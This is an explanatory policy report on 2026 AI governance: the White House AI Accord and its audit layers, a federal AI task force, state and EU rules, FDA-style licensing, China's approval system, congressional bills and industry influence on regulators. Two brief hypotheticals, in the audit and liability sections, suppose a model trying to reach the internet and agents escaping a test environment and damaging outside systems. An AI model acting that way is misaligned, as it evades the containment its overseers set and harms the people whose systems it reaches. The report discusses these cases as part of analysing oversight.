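Trump signed the Accord together with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the one-page text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

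- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company solves the problems.

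Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each signatory arranges its own auditor's access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company initially decides what they are intended to do. If a company's controls are meant to alert staff when a model tries to reach the internet, and they do so every time, the auditor can report success even if nobody is on duty at night to read the alerts. A good auditor would mention the lack of night staff, but the wording does not clearly require it.

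On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

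These dates make the Accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But a company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the two may agree on the scope of the work before anyone has settled what the auditor should measure. The auditor might use that month to argue for better standards, or it might equally accept whatever its new client proposes.

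The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Common standards would let outsiders compare companies, but competitors who agree on how they will work may face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A lawsuit doesn't prove the allegation, but the threat of one might make the companies cautious about setting strict standards together.

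Unfavourable audit findings go to the board committee. The Accord gives no outsider the power to delay a release, and the published commitments do not include making the findings public. The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the findings reach people who can act at once. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which few regulators can do, and a director who has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

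### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that set these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its other members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

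The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to complete its work, so its report is due around mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's scientific advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

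The Force's formal role is to coordinate and advise, but it has already told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Under its charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force is supposed to study, among other questions, whether the law should require such reports. For now, the warning carries weight because of the members' other jobs. A company that ignores the Force is ignoring the head of an agency that can investigate it and a senior official of a department that may buy its products.

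Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has described a possible arrangement in which independent auditors would report to company boards, while the government could still verify compliance and enforce it, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would add outside enforcement to the Accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objects that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. She wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view.

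### State and European law

Some American states have made certain safety practices mandatory for AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The developer still chooses the tests and sets the thresholds, but it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

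Neither law makes a developer hire an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315 does require safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors themselves, and the firm describes the state's new legislation as creating a process for validating AI auditors. A state that decides who may call themselves an auditor gains influence over audits without conducting any, because it can exclude firms it considers incompetent or too close to developers. It can also exclude good firms by mistake, which would leave developers with fewer to choose from.

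The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it does not. The developer must test such a model, and the Commission can demand documents, request access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so.

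If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

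| Regime | Who tests | Who pays | What follows from a bad result | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Federal officials; the NSA director designates models | The government; the order sets no fee | Up to 30 days of government access and a say in who gets the model early; no power to block release | Nobody under the order itself, which creates no enforceable rights |
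| The Accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The company | A report to a board committee, which should ensure a remedy | No appeal procedure |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Whatever its published framework provides; the attorney general can sue if the developer breaks it | The developer can defend itself in court |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission or its experts | The developer for its own tests, the Commission for those it runs | Orders to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw the model; fines | The developer, before the EU's courts |

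Only developers can bring the appeals in the table. Someone who thinks a model passed too easily usually has to persuade an official to act.

### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A company may legally refuse the June framework or leave the Accord, but it may find the consequences too harmful. Lawyers who advise such companies saw this early. Mondaq expects participation in the June framework to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. These forecasts come from firms that sell advice about regulation, so they are weak evidence of what companies later did, but better evidence of what lawyers told them. Developers also know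 that Washington can act without their consent, since it has used an export-control directive against Anthropic.

Government contracts are the most direct way to turn an evaluation into power over a developer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum, signed in June, that asks the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they use are robust, steerable and controllable. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that agencies were given 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. An agency could decide that only models that have gone through a government review meet its needs. The review would then be mandatory for companies that wanted the contract, though still voluntary for everyone else, and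 an agency with several suppliers could manage without one of them. The more a developer's business depends on government sales, the stronger this pressure is.

Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a company that advertises a safety measure it does not carry out. Suppose a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, but never hires one. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It could test a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, but would find it much harder to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false. A company that only said it "will aim" to convene a committee could argue that it tried.

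The FTC usually responds to a first offence by seeking an order that governs the company's future conduct, and it can ask for fines if the company breaks that order. Breaking a modest promise can therefore lead to years of official supervision. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that never mentioned an auditor deceives nobody by not having one. SB 53 removes part of this incentive by making large developers publish a framework, though they still decide much of what it contains.

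Courts may also turn common practice into an expectation. In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and what other companies do is evidence of what is reasonable. If five frontier developers hire outside auditors and a sixth does not, the sixth will have to explain why. The signatories have made it easier to argue that such a developer failed to take reasonable care, by declaring in the Accord that these controls and audits are critical to a safe future whether or not the law requires them.

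A company can be held liable even if it follows common practice. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. An AI developer with a weak audit could likewise be held liable even if every competitor's audit was just as weak.

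An audit report can become evidence in court. If an auditor warned that agents could escape a test environment, the company did nothing, and the agents later damaged someone's systems, a plaintiff's lawyer would want the jury to see the warning. Federal prosecutors may take an interest too. The Justice Department's AI task force plans to develop guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. An auditor with no power to stop a release can therefore still make it legally risky to ignore a finding, which gives the company a reason to press for mild wording before the report is final.

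## Licensing and approval before release

A company that disagrees with its auditor can release its model and dispute the report afterwards. Under a licensing law, the company needs an official's permission first, so the model stays off the market if the official never decides. People who want such a law for AI usually have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell. The AI researcher Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the comparison holds. Daniel Carpenter has studied the FDA for decades and co-edited the book on regulatory capture discussed earlier.

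### How drug approval works

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Firms follow the regulator's instructions on testing because they need its permission, and the tests give the regulator evidence for its decision.

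A new drug goes through roughly these stages:

1. The company tests a molecule on animals and gets the FDA's clearance to study it in people.
2. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers.
3. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients.
4. The company submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug.
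5. After approval, the FDA can require further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is weak, the FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug harms anyone, whereas a patient who sues has to prove harm. The FDA also follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, so it learns of problems before the company applies for approval.

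Most of the cost comes from the experiments, which are more extensive than companies would choose to run. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because of patents, so it always has another application coming. A good reputation with the FDA can improve the company's chances of approval and shorten the wait. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they would have even more reason to stay on good terms with a licensing official.

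The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Companies that won approval for new drugs in 2008 made 85 commitments to carry out further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. This fits the view that a regulator has the most leverage before it grants approval, though it doesn't prove that the companies stopped trying, since some studies are slow or struggle to find patients.

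### The power of delay

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept sending it back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She didn't know that the drug damaged unborn children. Doctors abroad discovered this late in 1961, after thousands of pregnant women had taken it. Merrell withdrew its application in 1962, and that same year Congress changed the law so that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

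Kelsey's delay protected the public, but an official with a bad reason can delay an application just as easily. Suppose a new AI model would earn its developer $2 million a day until rivals overtake it on a fixed date. An official privately asks for a change that would cost the developer $50 million and has nothing to do with safety. Refusing would prolong the review by 60 days and lose the developer $120 million, so it makes the change, even if it is sure that a court would eventually side with it. If the law instead requires a decision within 20 days, refusing costs at most $40 million, and the developer can turn the official down. The developer has a financial reason to give in only if the official can threaten more than 25 days of delay.

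The official in the example never rejects anything, so the developer has no refusal to challenge. American courts can order an agency that has delayed unreasonably to act, but suing also takes time. An auditor who made the same demand could only threaten a bad report, and the developer would keep earning $2 million a day while they argued.

Delay often has more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of reviewers. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA reviews. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that these fees covered 65 per cent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now worries that this arrangement gives the industry leverage over its regulator. Without such fees, an AI licensing office would depend on Congress to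 fund enough staff to decide on time.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Drug regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because a drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. An AI model, by contrast, can be changed by its developer or a customer, who can train it further on new data or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, such changes can alter the risk, which makes it hard to say when a changed model counts as a new product, or whether lessons from an incident with one version apply to another.

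If every change needed a new licence, developers would have to wait for permission to repair security flaws, but if none did, the product on sale would soon differ from the one approved. American law already offers a compromise for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes and, if the FDA approves it, make those changes without applying again. This works better for a program that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know in advance what the next round of training will change.

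No agreed trial for AI models exists either. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate statistically how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to many of the known risks of AI, and they expect other risks that nobody has imagined. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that show whether a bank could survive a crisis. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model could likewise pass every test its licence required and then cause a kind of harm that no test covered. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule simply because someone can imagine the end of the world.

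A regulator also has to know that a product exists. Drug trials are hard to keep secret because they involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians. AI developers can train and test models with far fewer outsiders involved. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the owners of data centres may notice it. This makes licensing more practical at the frontier, though cheaper training methods could change that. Regulators would also need staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

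Carpenter and Ezell describe conditions for licensing that AI doesn't meet now but might meet later, and they note that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method. On that view, governments could begin with testing and reporting rules and add a veto over releases once the tests are reliable enough to justify one. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years will find this too slow.

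The AI Now Institute looks at where a licensing rule should begin to apply, which it calls the regulatory perimeter. The FDA's rules apply when a company markets a drug, but an AI law that covered every company developing AI systems for its own use would treat Walmart as an AI company. A computing threshold avoids this, but the US government's 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use, so it exempted every model on the market. AI Now also objects that a system's risk depends heavily on where people use it, which can't be determined from its size.

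The AI Now Institute sees control over market entry as the FDA's "big stick", because fines are a minor expense for the largest technology companies. The FDA can also ban people who falsify records from the industry and have suspect products stopped at the border. Border checks wouldn't stop a foreign company from offering an AI model over the internet, so an AI regulator would have to rely on payment firms, cloud providers or network blocks to keep it out.

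### China's approval system

China has required approval for public AI services since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for research or internally. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and complete a filing.

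The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company assesses its own training data, model and safeguards against a technical standard.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, together with documents such as its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, test the service and pass the application to the CAC in Beijing.
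4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the service receives a number and appears on a public list.

The filing works as a licence, though its name suggests a notification, because a company can't lawfully open a covered service to the public without completing it. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. An app that only connects to a model with a completed filing can usually go through a simpler local registration.

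A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the national image, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

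The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each set, the service must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions include some on China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing all political questions. A national standard with the same general design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

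The CAC counted 302 services with completed filings at the end of 2024, including 238 that had completed them that year. The count reached 346 by 31 March 2025 and has grown since. These figures show that a government can put hundreds of AI services through approval and set a numerical pass mark. But the list contains only services that passed, so outsiders can tell little about how strict or slow the system is without knowing how many companies failed, gave up or changed their product while they waited.

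The Chinese case is also weak evidence about licences for dangerous abilities. The tests mostly measure the content of a service's answers, and a chatbot with acceptable answers might still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The rules also exempt internal use, so they would not have covered the 2026 breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Chinese government wrote its political demands into the published criteria for AI licences, so nobody had to twist a neutral safety rule to get censorship. The case shows that a licence can enforce political criteria efficiently if the law contains them, but it doesn't prove that AI licences turn into censorship, as critics of licensing may think. An American law with similar criteria would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the AI Now Institute expects constitutional challenges even to milder rules on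 how developers filter what their models say. The First Amendment offers less practical help when an official applies a neutral rule for an undisclosed political reason.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The June 2026 executive order bars officials from using its testing provisions to require a licence, so supporters of mandatory approval have turned to Congress. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, which requires no vote but can be blocked by a single senator. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the bill with Warner (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress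 Ahead of Midterms*). Because the Senate never voted, the episode is weak evidence of how much support the bill had.

Senator Mark Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act. His office (2026) described it as creating a mandatory environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before bringing it to market. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, they would not need the government's approval or have to fix what the NSA found. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this is compulsory inspection with a short delay, since the NSA couldn't use the results to refuse permission.

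Companies that ignored the July bill would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The developer in the earlier example, earning $2 million a day, would lose a twentieth of that to the minimum fine. The fine might persuade a small company to wait, but a large one in a close race might prefer to pay.

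In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four other members. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to audit developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The burden of proof would fall on the government. An official who was unsure about a new model would have to let it go ahead, whereas under an FDA-style law the official could block it by withholding approval.

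| System | What the company must do before release | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Prove safety and effectiveness in trials | The drug stays off the market |
| China's filing system | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing | The service stays closed to the public |
| Warner's July bill | Give the NSA access for at least 21 days | The company can release the model |
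| FRONTIER Act | Publish information, plan for severe risks and undergo outside review | Development continues |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told the same outlet that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. That support may explain why the FRONTIER Act relies on these measures and reserves the power to stop a company for emergencies.

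Senate negotiators considered going further. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The power to block models would amount to licensing only if companies had to wait for the government's decision before release. By 29 September bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Warner had already declined to endorse a bipartisan bill backed by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as a first step. He complained in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it concerned reports after an incident.

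Another senator had already faced the question of which AI systems a law should cover. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill that would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch controlled by the company. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A narrower definition of an advanced model might answer Paul's objection, but Congress would have to agree on one, and a licensing law would need it even more.

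Outside Congress, OpenAI recommended mandatory review of models in June, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI safety groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further. The letter contained no request for a licence before release, so support for strict AI rules doesn't necessarily mean support for licensing.

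### A licence or unwritten pressure

Developers have a reason to prefer a licensing law to the present arrangement, even though it would give officials more formal power. A good statute states what an applicant must prove, sets a deadline, requires written reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant appeal. When an official instead phones a developer and suggests postponing a release, the developer has none of these protections and may not know what would satisfy the official. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's unpredictable oversight and its opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belong to the opposition party, but companies that can't see the standards have the same complaint.

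Courts may also protect an applicant better than they did a few years ago. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A developer could now ask a judge to decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a licensing law covered its model. The AI Now Institute treats the ruling as an obstacle to effective regulation and advises legislators to state an agency's powers explicitly. That would also help developers, because they would know what the agency may demand.

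Licensing replaces unwritten pressure only if officials lose their other ways of applying it. An official who will decide on a developer's next model can still ask for a favour off the record, and the government keeps its powers over exports and purchasing unless Congress limits them. A statute with vague criteria and no deadline would leave the developer worse off than before, because the official could block the model's release by doing nothing.

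A licence doesn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state claims against makers of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld an award against a drug manufacturer to a musician who had lost her arm after an injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress would have to decide which rule applied to AI. If it chose the rule for devices, people harmed by an approved model could lose their claim for compensation even if the regulator had approved the model by mistake.

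## How companies bend the rules in their own favour

An official who tests AI models or decides on licences will sometimes learn something that a company would pay to keep quiet. Companies can also influence the rules before any testing begins, by advising the people who write them, hiring those people afterwards or funding election campaigns. Some critics think AI companies want strict safety rules that shut out rivals, while others think the companies talk about safety to avoid strict rules altogether.

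### The price of an official's silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed how an official can help a company by staying silent. In their mathematical model, a legislature regulates a company without knowing its true costs. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. The agency can report this proof or hide it, but cannot forge it. If the agency hides the proof, the legislature lets the company earn more than necessary, and the company can share the gain with the agency.

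The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose an official finds that a model is dangerous enough to need a review, and that hiding the finding is worth R to the company. The company can offer the official a favour, but secrecy is expensive, and the official may value the favour at less than it cost. For every $1 of benefit that reaches the official, the company spends that $1 and wastes a further λ dollars. The official does at least as well by reporting if the reward for an honest report, s, satisfies this condition:

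s ≥ R / (1 + λ)

If R is 100 and λ is 1, the company spends 2 for every 1 that the official receives. It won't spend more than 100, so the official can get at most 50 for keeping quiet. A reward of 50 for reporting matches that.

Now suppose the official's reward for honesty, counting pay, promotion and reputation, is only 30. The legislature can raise the reward to 50, or leave it at 30 and reduce the value of silence to the company from 100 to 60, since half of 60 is 30. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should reduce the stakes, even if some efficiency is lost. In their setting, the legislature does this by reimbursing more of the company's actual costs, so the company gains less by hiding them but also has less reason to cut them. An AI law could reduce the stakes by shortening the wait for a flagged model, though this would also leave less time to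 examine a dangerous one.

Rewards alone can't do much at the frontier, where the sums are very large. If hiding a finding spares a company a 30-day wait and the model earns $2 million a day, the official's silence is worth $60 million to the company. With λ at 1, the official would need a reward of $30 million to report the finding. Laws against bribery help by raising λ. If the company had to spend $100 for every $1 that reached the official, λ would be 99 and a reward of $600,000 would be enough. A well-paid job after government service is harder to deal with, because the company gets useful work for the salary and may waste nothing.

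The model leaves out the many officials who would refuse a bribe of any size. Officials in the model also have either clear proof or none, whereas the results of AI tests often need interpretation. An official can help a company without hiding anything, by reading a doubtful result generously. The model is more useful for comparing rules. If a law lets an AI system go on sale unless someone objects, an official can help the company by doing nothing. Under a licensing law like the one for medicines, the official has to approve the system, which leaves a record.

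### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues showed each of their 17 interviewees a table of possible channels of industry influence and asked which ones mattered most. They set bribery aside as less relevant to the United States, and it hardly features in accounts of American AI policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The table below gives the counts for nine channels.

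| Channel | What a company does | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials at meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds researchers or gives them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds facts or publishes favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' respect for its expertise or prestige | 7 |
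| Media capture | Pays for coverage or builds ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays the work of standards bodies | 1 |

The counts are of interviews in which a channel came up as important, so they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the list the researchers showed them may have prompted some answers. None of the interviewees worked for a developer, so the companies' own account is missing.

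Companies can set the agenda innocently, for example by holding a workshop on AI risks for officials and choosing which risks to discuss. One interviewee thought police and military uses had been ignored because of the attention to AI-generated text and images. Several worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for legislation. Such a policy may contain good ideas, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, but the company decided which duties to include. Companies may also prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are weakest. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

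Companies use the same advantage more directly through information management, by controlling what they disclose. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its methods from competitors, but officials still have to rely on what it chooses to tell them.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* gives a larger count, based on 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It sorted the articles' contents into 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases. The researchers chose articles about events where lobbying was likely, and journalists tend to report conflict, so the count is weak evidence of how often companies succeed, but better evidence of the variety of methods that reporters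 have noticed.

### Written comments to agencies

Federal agencies in the United States usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. A company with more technical knowledge than everyone else could supply most of the evidence through these comments. To check whether this happens, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

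Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at around eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to capture the information regulators receive.

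Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses. These associations often represent the same businesses, so Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations.

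A citation count is a rough measure of influence. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may cite nothing and still tell an agency more than a university that cites fifty sources. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure what regulators did with the comments, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule. They do cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Other research they cite finds that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, so comments may still help companies, even if better evidence is not the reason. Companies can also use private meetings, which leave far fewer records for researchers to count.

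### Lobbyists, jobs and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, AI companies and their representatives accounted for 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though that covered many subjects besides AI.

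These totals measure access and effort, so they show whom officials hear from. They don't show whether a lobbyist asked for a weaker rule or a workable one, and a company will also spend more when it is threatened by bad legislation. Several interviewees also described trade associations that lobby against almost any rule on general-purpose AI, which lets a member company support regulation under its own name while its association opposes it. An official who hears the same objection from a dozen companies and their association may take it for the whole industry's view.

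People also move between government and the companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. No public evidence suggests that either changed a finding to please a company. The institute needed people who understood frontier models, and most of them had worked for a developer or might want to later. Stricter limits on later employment would protect the institute's independence but could make it harder to hire competent staff.

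Interviewees gave Wei and colleagues more troubling examples. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Microsoft might have had two for other reasons, such as its size. The interviewees disagreed about how much these moves from government to industry mattered in 2024, and some expected them to matter more once binding rules existed.

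Election money also reaches legislators, whom Laffont and Tirole treated as guardians of the public interest. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta committed $65 million to its own political groups, mostly for state elections.

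These figures date from the start of the election year, when Leading the Future had raised about six times Anthropic's gift. They show that AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation strongly enough to pay for opposing campaigns, so it is hard to speak of one industry position. Each side may still be pursuing its own interest. An investor in many young companies gains if they face few rules, while a company with a reputation for safety gains if the law requires what it already does.

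Money can also influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who, in its view, wanted to kill America's technological future. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Researchers who track donations would miss a legislator who dropped a bill for fear of a hostile campaign.

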